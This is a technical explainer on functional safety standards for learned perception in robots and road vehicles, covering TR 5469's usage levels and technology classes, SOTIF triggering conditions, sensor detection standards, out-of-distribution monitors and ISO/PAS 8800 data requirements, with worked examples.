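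Treating the network's weights as settings fits poorly with the rules for software-based parameterisation, which suit values that a person enters and can check, such as a speed limit of 250 mm/s. Both machinery standards have such rules, as does ISO 10218-1:2025, and IEC 62061 explicitly calls the procedure "manual parameterization". For ISO 10218-1:2025, Hartmann and colleagues mention checksums and identifiers as means of verification. A checksum can confirm that the robot has loaded the intended weights, but nobody can confirm by inspection that ten million weights are the right ones.

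IEC 62061 is more explicit than ISO 13849-1 about its limits. Its consolidated edition of March 2026 excludes the design of complex programmable electronics, including systems on a chip and microcontroller boards, and leaves it to IEC 61508. The design of a smart camera with a built-in person detector therefore falls under IEC 61508, while the machine builder can use IEC 62061 to integrate the finished device. The software clause describes two levels of development, each with its own steps for design, coding and testing. The standard has no clause on AI, and IEC's five-page *Amendment 2* (2026) did not add one.

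Hartmann and colleagues report that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires PL b or SIL 1 for the safety functions of Class I robots, whose manipulators weigh at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 N and move at no more than 250 mm/s. All other robots are Class II and need PL d or SIL 2. These robot classes are unrelated to the technology classes in TR 5469. IEC 61508-3 makes no recommendation for or against AI fault correction for Class I robots, but advises against it for Class II.

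Conventional sensors can measure the quantities needed for several of the standard's safety functions, such as limits on speed, stopping time and stopping distance. Developers have more reason to use learned perception for speed and separation monitoring, which slows or stops the robot as a person approaches. For the control system, ISO 10218-1 refers developers to ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. IEC 62061 refers those who build their own smart camera to IEC 61508, whose draft third edition refers them to TS 22440 if the camera uses a class II network.

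## What route does ISO/IEC TR 5469 open for learned components?

ISO and IEC published the technical report TR 5469 in January 2024 to help developers decide whether and how they can use AI in safety functions. It contains guidance but no requirements. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) calls it an initial guide that still has gaps.

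TR 5469 offers guidance and contains no requirements for a product to meet, though companies sometimes refer to it as if a product could pass or fail it. GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety* (June 2026) lists it with IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 among the standards that Agility's humanoid robot Digit is to meet before certification. An assessor can still check how Agility used the guidance.

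TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that conventional safety functions guard, and as a tool for designing a safety function, for example by writing its code. IEC 61508 places inherently safe design before protective functions and information for users after them. TR 5469 offers no method for AI in either of these steps, so it does not cover a network that helps an engineer design a robot arm too weak to injure anyone.

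### Usage levels and technology classes

The usage level describes how directly the AI can affect a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards text presents the following scheme as an example, so developers are free to use another:

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically |
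| B1 | Serves only during development; the resulting function can make decisions automatically |
| B2 | Serves only during development; no automatic decisions are possible |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it, thanks to sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour |

The technology classes are those in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I, class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known for class III.

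A single component can contain elements of different classes. The C++ libraries that run a network are class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A model learned from data can still be class I. For example, if an engineer fits a formula with three coefficients to measured stopping distances, a reviewer can check each coefficient against the physics of the brake. TR 5469 allows developers to treat such a model as class I once people have analysed and verified its parameters. The parameters of a neural network are often too complex to analyse and verify in this way.

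TR 5469 combines technology class and usage level in a table with three possible results. Developers can apply the risk reduction concepts of existing standards to class I technology at every usage level, and to any class at level D. For class II at levels A1 to C, they need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they assemble from the existing standards and the additional measures TR 5469 describes. For class III at levels A1 to C, no suitable methods were known when TR 5469 was published.

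The table has the same entry for class II at every usage level from A1 to C. According to TR 5469, the additional methods differ in effectiveness between usage levels, but the table does not show how. A developer can see from it that a person detector and a grasping policy both need extra requirements, but not how much stricter the detector's should be.

At levels A1 to C, the table also allows only learning that ends before deployment. An arm whose grasping policy affects a safety function could not keep adjusting that policy after every attempt. The developer would have to freeze the policy, retrain a copy offline and install the result as a new version. Otherwise the robot's behaviour would gradually drift from what the developer tested. Elsewhere TR 5469 is less strict and advises very careful consideration before using such adaptive systems at levels A to C. Only level D explicitly permits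 learning in operation.

### Five robot designs

To find the usage level, a developer first checks whether the AI works in the safety-related system while the robot is running. If it does, the level is A1 or A2. If the AI is used only during development, the level is B1 or B2. Otherwise, the level is C or D.

In an example in TR 5469, a mobile robot carries materials around a warehouse, and a network turns its camera images into a depth image, which gives a distance for each pixel. Conventional software converts this into a 3D view, checks whether anything is too close and orders a protective stop if so. The network is at level A1 even though the stopping rule is conventional code. If the network places a person at 4 m who is actually at 2 m, the rule, applied correctly, will find no violation and the robot will drive on. The example puts the network in class II and leaves the conventional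 parts to existing standards.

A network that diagnoses a sensor is normally at level A2. It might monitor a safety scanner's readings and warn the maintenance team when the window gets dirty. According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis. If the scanner's own self-tests already detect dirt, the network contributes little. If the calculated performance level depends on the network finding the dirt, a missed warning is much more serious. If the warning automatically stops the robot, A1 seems the better fit.

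The third design is an AI tool that writes safety code, such as a language model that writes the code for evaluating a light curtain's signals. The model never runs on the robot, but its code triggers stops automatically, so the level is B1. A tool that only suggests test cases for a programmer's code would fit B2.

The technology class is harder to determine here. The language model would probably be class III, for which the table has no route at B1. But people can read, trace and test the code it produces like any other code, which points to class I. The classification clause does not settle whether the developer should classify the tool or its output. Classifying the output makes more sense if somebody reviews every line.

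A learned grasping policy that changes how often a safety stop is triggered belongs at level C. Suppose a safety function cuts motor power whenever the arm reaches over a boundary. A conventional program triggers the stop 20 times a day and the learned policy 200 times. Even if every stop works, the contactors switch ten times as often and wear out sooner, so the builder has to recalculate their failure rate. There are also ten times as many occasions when a failed stop could hurt someone.

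If such a policy is a large network for which nobody can identify suitable methods, it is class III, and the table has no route for it at level C, even though a conventional safety function guards the arm. Yet this arrangement is one of the three uses in TR 5469's stated scope. The developer's best option is probably to design the stop for the fastest motion and the most frequent demands that the hardware allows, and then argue that the policy cannot affect the stop and so belongs at level D.

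The clearest case of level D is a fully segregated planner, such as one that chooses which shelf a warehouse robot visits next and runs in a sandbox so that a crash cannot take memory or computing time from the safety functions. Its technology class then makes no difference. Separate computing is not always enough for level D, however, because a planner that starts sending the robot through a crowded aisle makes the protective stop act more often. This indirect effect is a reason to assign level C.

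Flehmig and colleagues faced a similar choice with a system outside robotics. Their AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels and shows the forecast to human operators. An independent conventional system shuts refuelling down when the hydrogen concentration reaches the flammability limit. They chose level D because the AI cannot interfere with the shutdown. Level C would also be defensible, because the AI is meant to let operators act early enough to avoid a shutdown, and TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Level C would rule out updating the model in operation.

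### From a desired property to an acceptance criterion

For class II technology, developers still have to find the additional requirements. TR 5469 organises this search by dividing an AI system into three stages. In data acquisition, developers gather the data. In knowledge induction, they turn the data and human expertise into a model, mainly by training. In processing, the model computes outputs from new inputs. The division is meant to ensure that developers analyse the data separately, a step that a conventional software life cycle does not include.

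At each stage, the developer names the properties the component should have, breaks each into topics, selects methods for each topic and derives acceptance criteria from them. An overall argument, for example in a safety case, then has to show that these criteria are consistent with a general principle for acceptable risk, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable.

For the warehouse robot's depth network, for example, one property that matters during data acquisition is specifiability, which here means being able to state what the training images must contain. The developer could list the floors, lighting conditions and postures found in the warehouse and require a minimum number of images for each. For knowledge induction, the annex includes domain shift, a difference between the training environment and the place of use. One method would be to leave a whole warehouse out of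 the training data and test the network there. The criterion could be a maximum depth error in that test.

The annex gives more detail on verifiability at the processing stage. The developer must first define a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate, and then measure performance for single pixels, images, sequences and the whole data set. A pixel might count as correct if its distance is within 10 cm of the true value. An image might count as correct if enough of the pixels on a person are correct for the conventional software to react.

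The developer can derive the limit on consecutive missed detections from the robot's motion. At 1.5 m/s and 20 images per second, the robot travels 7.5 cm between images. If the protective distance includes an extra 30 cm for missed detections of a person standing still, the network may miss that person in at most four consecutive images. The developer would then set the share of test sequences in the data set that must stay within this limit.

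For verifiability, the developer also has to relate these measurements to existing sensor standards such as IEC 61496-1. Tests have to combine conditions too, because a network may cope with dim light or a shiny floor alone but fail when they occur together. And the developer should decide before testing how much data is enough, so that nobody stops as soon as the results look good. The annex gives no numerical thresholds, so the developer would have to justify the 10 cm, the four images and the number of sequences.

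The annex analyses only this one property, then states that the same analysis applies to the others and that the network is therefore class II. The class results from the analysis, so a developer cannot look it up at the start of a project. It can also change when researchers find new methods.

### The criticism from the German accident insurers' institute

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer of IFA criticised both scales in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, an article for KAN, Germany's commission on occupational safety and standardisation. They were writing about a draft that they expected to be published in mid-2022. They objected that the technology class depended solely on compliance with existing or future functional safety standards, while the features of the technology "play no role whatsoever". Defining the class this way is close to circular, since the committees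 were writing TR 5469 because existing standards did not deal with AI. Steimers and Bömer suggested clause 8 as a better basis, as it describes features such as transparency, the complexity of the environment and resistance to manipulated inputs.

The published text still defines the classes by whether standards and additional methods are sufficient, but features also play a role. Developers judge sufficiency against a set of properties. Clause 8 gives typical examples of these properties, and a note describes the factors in that clause as highly relevant to the classification. A formula with three coefficients and a neural network also differ in their features.

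TR 5469 has no rule for deriving a class from features. Two competent developers could examine the same depth network and disagree, with one choosing class II because she knows a suitable test method and the other choosing class III. The objection still holds to that extent.

Steimers and Bömer also objected that the usage levels ignore the risk of the application, which is still true of the published table. A network that stops a small tabletop arm and one that stops a loaded forklift are both at level A1, and both may be class II. This omission probably matters less in practice than the vague boundary between classes, because the SIL or PL required for each function already reflects the risk.

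Annex C also grades some measures by how demanding the requirements are. Four postures, three light levels and three floors give 36 combinations. The middle grade requires every pair of values to occur together at least once, which 12 well-chosen combinations can achieve. The high grade may require every combination of three values, which means all 36. The annex does not tie these grades to a SIL or PL, so the forklift's developer would still have to justify the choice of grade.

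### From guidance to requirements: ISO/IEC TS 22440

ISO and IEC are now turning the guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can contain requirements. BSI originally proposed the specification in *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1* because the general functional safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI difficult for industries to adopt. The committees first planned a single document and later divided it into requirements (part 1), guidance (part 2) and examples of application (part 3).

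All three parts deal with the same uses of AI as TR 5469, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 3* adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. DIN says developers are to apply part 1 together with the relevant functional safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. For part 2, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* also mentions security threats that can affect safety and details specific to machine learning. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Its convenor, Riccardo Mariani, also led the work on TR 5469 and heads industry safety at NVIDIA, a major supplier of AI computers, according to NVIDIA's profile page *Riccardo Mariani*.

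Some of the draft's content became public at the European Robotics Forum in 2026. The IET blog post *Robotics standards and the pathway to deployment* by Jelizaveta Konstantinova describes a life cycle of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment and monitoring. Faults can come from gaps or drift in the data, from limits in the model's design, or from how the system interacts with its surroundings. Developers must evaluate performance on representative data and state a confidence level. During operation, an AI monitor looks for declining performance, and people can supervise the system.

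Kindermann (2025), in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, describes where the work was heading shortly before the group's meeting in Sydney. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wants AI developers to adopt requirements management and configuration management, and to provide solid proof that a concept is valid. He thinks that anyone who defended AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but that developers may one day have to justify not using it.

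The committees registered the three parts as separate projects in May 2024, part 1 on 6 May according to Genorma's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. The comment period on part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft under development. The third edition of IEC 61508 may therefore refer developers of class II components to a specification that is not yet finished.

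## How can hazards be handled when perception errs without any fault?

Even when a car's camera and computer work as designed, the car can brake hard because its software mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, does not cover this case because it deals with faults and assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 fills this gap for cars under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies.

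A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification, for example if it doesn't mention that people may sit on the floor. It can also be a performance insufficiency, a limit on the equipment's capability, such as a camera's range. Either can exist for years without consequences. A triggering condition is a condition in a scenario that activates the insufficiency and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. In the braking example, the insufficiency is the software's tendency to misclassify, and the triggering condition is whatever made this sign look like a vehicle.

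ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. Under IEC 61508, failing to detect a kneeling worker would also count as one. But in practice, a programmer repairs a fault by making the product match its specification, whereas an insufficiency may require a different specification, a better sensor or a restriction on use.

The root cause of a perception error determines whether it falls under ISO 26262, which covers faults, or ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of sensor problems, assigns a photodetector that has lost sensitivity to ISO 26262 and light scattered by airborne droplets to ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside falls under both. Functional insufficiencies seem to be more common than faults in road tests. *The Safety Shell*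 (2023) cites an investigation of disengagements, which occur when an automated driving system stops driving or a person takes over. Faults accounted for 14% of them and functional insufficiencies for 69%.

ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate tampering. Direct misuse can itself trigger hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a city. Similarly, a supervisor might send a robot designed for indoor use into an outdoor yard. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without causing the error. ISO's example is a driver who falls asleep when they should be watching the system. Similarly, a worker might trust a robot so much that they turn their back on it, against instructions, and can no longer dodge it.

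### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a robot that detects people with a camera, the four areas could contain the following:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A standing worker in good light, whom the robot detects in tests | A crouching worker, whom the robot misses in tests |
| Unknown | An untested jacket that the robot would detect | An untested protective suit that the robot would miss |

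The developer tries to shrink both hazardous areas. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes identifying a hazard as moving it from unknown to known, and mitigating it as moving it from hazardous to safe. For example, the developer might discover the problem with the protective suit in a site trial and then change the robot so that it stops for people wearing one.

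*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian-braking system, begins with requirements and a risk analysis. If the system's expected response to the triggering conditions is acceptable, the developer moves on to testing. Otherwise, the developer modifies the function and repeats the analysis.

Finding the triggering conditions is the weak point. *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (Wan, 2025) reports that no mature method exists for finding them systematically. Simulation can help. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates scenarios for an autonomous system and expresses each safety requirement as a number g, such as the clearance to an obstacle minus the required clearance. If g falls below zero at any moment, the whole scenario counts as a triggering condition. ISO's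 definition is narrower, so an engineer would still have to identify which feature of the scenario caused the failure. A simulator also cannot reveal conditions it does not model, such as steam.

### A mobile manipulator that misses people

Suppose a mobile manipulator, a robot arm on a wheeled base, carries crates through a food factory. The base drives at 1.5 m/s. A camera network has to detect anyone within 3 m, and conventional software then stops the base and the arm. The analysis might begin with four triggering conditions:

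| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Hazardous behaviour | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker crouches | Few crouching people in the training images | The base keeps driving towards the worker | More such images, and a laser scanner at shin height |
| A pallet half hides a worker | Too little of the body is visible | The base passes the pallet at full speed as the worker steps out | A speed limit of 0.5 m/s beside pallets |
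| Steam from cleaning | Too little contrast | The base drives into the cloud | A stop when the camera loses sight of markers 3 m away |
| Low sun through a dock door | Overexposed pixels | The arm swings towards a worker standing in the glare | A stop when part of the image is overexposed, and a blind on the door |

The pallet example shows why more training data does not always solve the problem. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) analyses a similar case, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle, and traces the problem to a specification that omitted hidden areas where people might be. The remedy is to include such areas in the car's model of its surroundings and define how the car should behave near them. For the robot, this means treating the space behind every pallet as possibly occupied.

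The speed limit follows from the stopping distance. If the robot takes 0.4 s to react and then slows by 1.5 m/s every second, stopping from its full speed of 1.5 m/s takes 0.60 m of travel before braking and 0.75 m during braking, or 1.35 m in total. If a worker steps out and becomes visible only when the robot is 0.6 m away, the robot would hit them at full speed. From 0.5 m/s, it would stop in about 0.28 m.

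Next, the developer sets an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is tolerable. For example, the criterion might allow the robot to drive towards an undetected crouching worker at most once in a million operating hours. If the robot encounters a crouching worker once every 50 hours, it will have 20,000 encounters in that time, so the network and the scanner together may miss at most one in 20,000. In another factory, where the robot encounters a crouching worker every hour, the same criterion allows only one miss in a million encounters.

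ISO distinguishes this criterion from the validation target, a value that the developer uses to argue that the criterion is met. Here the target could be a number of passes by a crouching dummy without a missed detection. That number depends on the statistical confidence required. The choice of dummy also matters. For driverless agricultural machines, KAN (2025) wants test dummies that represent adults and children in everyday clothing, in postures that include standing, lying and kneeling.

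Good performance in clear air is weak evidence of good performance in steam. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether a lidar detector's performance target also holds under other triggering conditions. A single confidence threshold for several conditions has to pass a test in each one, with the permitted probability of error divided by the number of conditions. If the total is 5% and there are four conditions, each test may use only 1.25%. The tested target limits false detections. The paper also proposes a target for missed objects, which is the one a person detector would mainly need.

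The last step is to judge the remaining risk, separately for known and unknown scenarios. Suppose the robot passes all the dummy tests, but in the final week of a four-week supervised trial it misses a worker whose upper body is hidden by a large box. The developer can add this case to the known scenarios and fix it. But if a new hazardous condition appeared this late in the trial, there are probably more to find. A cautious developer would extend the trial, or release the robot only for aisles that people do not use during its shift.

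### From public roads to workplaces

ISO 21448 applies to series-production road vehicles, and some of its assumptions fit robots poorly. A car maker can analyse one vehicle for all its customers because they drive on roads that follow common rules. A robot maker may sell the same arm to a bakery and a foundry, and at each site an integrator chooses the gripper, the layout and often the camera positions. Completing the table of triggering conditions therefore requires both the maker's knowledge of the network's weaknesses and the integrator's knowledge of the site.

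Exposure is also harder to estimate in a factory than on the road. ISO suggests deriving an acceptable accident rate from traffic statistics, and its bibliography lists several national and European accident databases. A factory would need to know how often people crouch near a robot, and it would normally have to collect that data itself.

Robots also work much closer to people than cars do. A car mainly has to keep its distance from pedestrians, while a manipulator may hand someone a crate. At arm's length, the camera may see only a sleeve and a hand, so a network that recognises whole people can fail when the robot is most likely to touch someone.

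Makers of other machines have begun to adapt the approach. Kumar and Bagalwadi (2025), in *Ensuring Functional Safety and SOTIF for Autonomous Off-Highway Vehicles*, combine it with machinery standards in a framework for mining haulage. *Cybersecurity Pathways Towards CE-Certified Autonomous Forestry Machines* (2024) reports that forestry lacks varied real-world data. Simulation could fill the gap, but developers would first have to validate the simulated sensors, weather and human movement. ISO is drafting a dedicated standard, ISO 6135, for excavators and similar machines. Under ISO's committee draft *Earth moving machinery*, developers would also apply the process when they adapt an existing system to a new operating domain. A similar rule would suit robots that move between sites. The draft excludes machines that keep learning in operation.

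### Two attempts with robots

The closest published example to the mobile manipulator is a fixed arm that has to stop for people but not for automated vehicles. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues developed its person detector at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS and describe it in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*. Three ceiling cameras cover the arm from different angles, so a person hidden from one may be visible to another. The team followed the life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800, the automotive specification on AI safety, and looked for situations in which common detectors fail.

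Its test set had 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25.2%. The team deliberately included difficult cases, so this rate is not an estimate of everyday performance. The misses fell into three groups: people partly hidden by objects, people in unusual poses, such as tying a shoe, and people with an unexpected appearance, such as someone in a fire protection suit. The team added conventional motion detection, which needs no training images, as a back-up, but left evaluating such measures to the next round of development.

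The team aimed for PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and calculated that nine consecutive images would be enough, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this holds only if the errors are independent, which they would not be if a worker spent several seconds tying a shoe. The calculation also wrongly compares a probability per nine images with a rate per hour. At ten images per second, an hour contains 4,000 separate groups of nine, so with somebody always in view, even independent errors would produce about 0.016 complete misses per hour, some 1,600 times the limit. Waiting for nine images could also take 0.9 s, in which a person walks 1.4 m.

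*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, Amazon Robotics, 2026) analyses a warehouse robot using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for commands that are unsafe in a given context, whether or not a component has failed. The analysis identified hazards similar to those that ISO 21448 covers. In one scenario, the network has not learned to recognise staff in yellow vests. In another, new lighting lowers the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. In a third, 15 people and 8 robots in one scene slow the response to 116 ms, although every component stays within its specification.

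These figures describe scenarios, not measurements, and in March 2026 Amazon had not yet scheduled a pilot with ten robots. The analysis does show that STPA can find triggering conditions that a list of component faults would omit. Its proposed detection criterion is less convincing, because it requires the robot to detect hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 scenarios, so the robot could fail in 1,000 and still pass. Whether that is tolerable depends on which scenarios it fails and how often they occur.

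### Detection limits in machinery standards

Machinery standards have long dealt with imperfect sensors. The IEC 61496 series specifies test objects that represent parts of an adult's body by their shape and reflectivity, in typical indoor conditions. A light curtain that detects 30 mm rods can detect a hand without having to recognize it as one.

A network that recognises people does not fit this approach. IEC (2022), the part of the series on certain camera-based devices with their own lighting, omits requirements for complex classification of the detected object. The devices it covers can detect that something has entered a zone, but a network that stops the robot for people and not for pallets has to classify what it detects.

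IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, is less restrictive and covers any sensor technology, as well as combinations of sensors, outdoor use and the classification of objects. IEC is now turning it into a full standard, and the vote on the draft closed in May 2026. According to IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the Slovenian edition of that draft, general functional safety standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect a specified object under particular environmental conditions. The draft therefore sets out how to specify and test this capability, and includes an annex on children's body sizes. Kurzidem and colleagues used the 2019 specification when they set their performance level.

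IEC's 2023 companion document on algorithms provides one flowchart for algorithms based on requirements and another for those based on training data. Learned perception is therefore within the scope of the series, but its limits are hard to state. Detection capability applies only within the limits of use that the manufacturer specifies, so failing to detect something outside them does not count as a loss of this capability. A scanner's maker can specify a minimum reflectivity, which an integrator can compare with the ranges for skin and clothing in the 2023 document. But the maker of a neural network would have to specify limits for posture, clothing and background, and might not know where they lie.

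Test objects are another problem. A rod with the right diameter and reflectivity can stand in for a finger if the sensor responds only to those properties, but a neural network may respond to a dummy's face or the folds in its clothes. The result can depend on which figures the tester uses, as in the solar-site study by Agarwal and colleagues, so a pass with one dummy may not hold for people.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

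Even a well-tested robot can end up outside its operating domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that a pilot is expected to avoid extreme weather, but an autonomous system has to avoid such conditions itself unless somebody else does. One way is to use a monitor, a program that flags inputs unlike those in the training data so that the robot can slow down or stop.

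A simple monitor raises an alarm when the network's own confidence is low. Another kind records the outputs of one of the network's inner layers for thousands of training images, then raises an alarm if the layer's outputs for a new image are further from the recorded ones than a set threshold. Other monitors compare the outputs of several networks and react when they conflict.

The developer can set the false-alarm rate directly by choosing the threshold on familiar images. At 30 images per second, however, even one false alarm per thousand images means 108 per hour. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number, but it would also delay the response to a real one.

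The detection rate is harder to establish because it depends on which unfamiliar images the tester has collected. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of the unfamiliar images in a test. That rate would apply in the factory only if the unfamiliar images there resembled those in the test, which is difficult to show for conditions nobody has thought of. Even if the rate did apply, false alarms could far outnumber detections. If the monitor also flags 1% of familiar images, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar in operation, then in a million images it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms.

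The response must also be fast enough. Negri proposes a monitor that, within 2 s of an unfamiliar input, sensor degradation or drift, commands the robot to slow to 0.5 m/s. At its top speed of 2 m/s, the robot could travel 4 m before the command came, enough to cross the entire 2 m zone around a person where the same analysis limits it to 1 m/s.

A monitor can also fail in the same cases as its detector. If the network does not react to a crouching worker, its inner layers may produce much the same outputs as for an empty floor, so a monitor that reads those layers has nothing unusual to flag. Confidence scores do not help when the network detects nothing, or when it is confidently wrong, which Negri lists among the robot's hazards. The training images may even contain many half-hidden people whom the network never learned to detect. A monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs would then be correct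 to raise no alarm, and the robot would still drive on.

Checks that do not use the network avoid some of these problems. Fraunhofer IESE's *Pioneering situation aware autonomy and safety* recommends assessing image quality, such as exposure, before any detection takes place. This would catch glare regardless of the network's output, but not a crouching worker in a sharp, well-lit image. Motion detection could catch the worker if they move, though a worker who keeps still would remain hard to find. It suits the fixed ceiling cameras at Fraunhofer IKS, but on a mobile manipulator the whole image shifts as the base drives, so the software would first have to separate the worker's movement from the robot's own.

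## What can robot makers take from the automotive standard ISO/PAS 8800?

When a hazard analysis shows that a detector misses crouching people, somebody has to turn that finding into requirements on the network and its training images. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives carmakers guidance on this step. Robot makers can borrow its method, especially for data, but they have to work out the numbers themselves. They can't claim conformity because the specification covers only series-production road vehicles. ISO also offers it as a reference for AI outside the vehicle that has no guidance of its own, but only for equipment that affects the vehicle's safety, such as an external object detector.

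### Why two standards were not enough

ISO 26262 deals with faults and ISO 21448 with functional insufficiencies, but together they do not fully cover learned components. ISO 26262 leaves gaps for machine learning, which PAS 8800 analyses in an annex, and ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. According to ISO, an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance falls outside ISO 21448 but within PAS 8800.

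PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 without replacing them. Developers still handle hardware faults and ordinary programming errors under ISO 26262, and they still analyse hazards for the whole vehicle. PAS 8800 applies once that analysis has assigned a safety requirement to the AI system. In the first step of its life cycle, developers refine this requirement into measurable properties of the model, such as a detection rate in rain.

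Datasets have their own life cycle. Developers analyse what a dataset could be missing, write requirements for it, design and build it, check it against the requirements, confirm that it suits its purpose, and maintain it. In a separate analysis, they trace wrong outputs to their causes. If a car brakes late because its network did not detect a kneeling pedestrian, the cause might be too few kneeling people in the training images. After release, the manufacturer collects data from the road, reassesses the risk and, if necessary, retrains the model and approves it again.

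A robot developer who has already classified a component under TR 5469 can still use this method. PAS 8800 doesn't use the TR 5469 classes, but ISO matches the PAS 8800 guidance to usage levels A1, A2 and C. Carmakers also have ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), for complete automated driving systems at levels 3 and 4, where the car drives itself under defined conditions. An annex to ISO/TS 5083 applies PAS 8800 to these systems.

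### From a pedestrian to a training image

Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, has published a worked example for BSI, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). He starts from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and derives a requirement that the detector find a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of video frames and place it within 1.2 m of its true position. He then derives requirements for the model and then for its data.

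The same steps work for pedestrians. Suppose the vehicle-level goal is that a car driving at up to 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, brakes in time for anyone who enters its path. If the car takes 0.5 s to react and then slows by 6 m/s every second, it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 6) ≈ 23 m

to stop. A detection range of 30 m leaves some margin. Stopping takes about 2.8 s, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.5 m, so the system also has to watch about 5 m on either side of the path.

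The goal also needs a number. If the vehicle-level analysis permits one late detection per million kilometres, and the car has to brake for a pedestrian every 100 km, the system may be late for one pedestrian in 10,000. The developer could then write requirements like these:

| Level | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Detect pedestrians up to 30 m ahead in time to brake; late for at most one in 10,000 | Measured stopping distances; tests of the complete system in the car |
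| Model | Meet a set detection rate in each combination of light, weather and posture | Results for each combination, on images collected by a separate team |
| Data relevance | Images match the car's camera and its mounting position | Comparison of the cameras and viewpoints |
| Data accuracy | Boxes enclose the whole body, including hidden parts | Random checks of the annotators' work |
| Data completeness | Enough pedestrians of every relevant size in the image | Counts by size and condition |

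The last row follows from the detection range. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 1 m tall child 30 m away appears 1,000 × 1 / 30 ≈ 33 pixels tall. The dataset therefore needs many pedestrians who appear that small.

PAS 8800 requires developers to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement on the AI system, which helps when the design changes. For example, if the manufacturer raises the top speed to 60 km/h, the stopping distance grows to 31.5 m. The 30 m detection range is then too short, and the dataset must include pedestrians who appear even smaller in the images. Nobody can trace the new speed to particular parameters in the network, but the developer can see which images are missing.

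### Where the derivation can go wrong

The step from system requirements to model requirements is the easiest to get wrong. Hawkins combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, and requires at least 0.90. He notes that the developer must justify this threshold against all three original requirements. A detector that finds nine in ten signs, places them perfectly and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90 but fails the 95% requirement. For pedestrians, a separate limit on misses would be safer.

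A percentage of frames is not enough either, because a detector could score 95% by detecting the same 19 of 20 pedestrians in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. The table therefore counts late detections per pedestrian.

Completeness can require more data than it first appears to. Hawkins lists six features that can vary: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. With three or four grades for each, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible. His example has about 52,000 images, or roughly 30 per combination if they were spread evenly. That is less than one image per combination for each of the 43 types of sign. Heavy rain was too rare in the collected images, so the example adds synthetic ones.

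The images also come from Germany, while the car is meant for British roads. In the example, the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use and confirm that the two cameras are comparable. But British traffic drives on the left, so roadside signs will often appear on the other side of the image. The relevance checks don't cover this. A robot maker who reuses images from another customer's warehouse could make a similar mistake.

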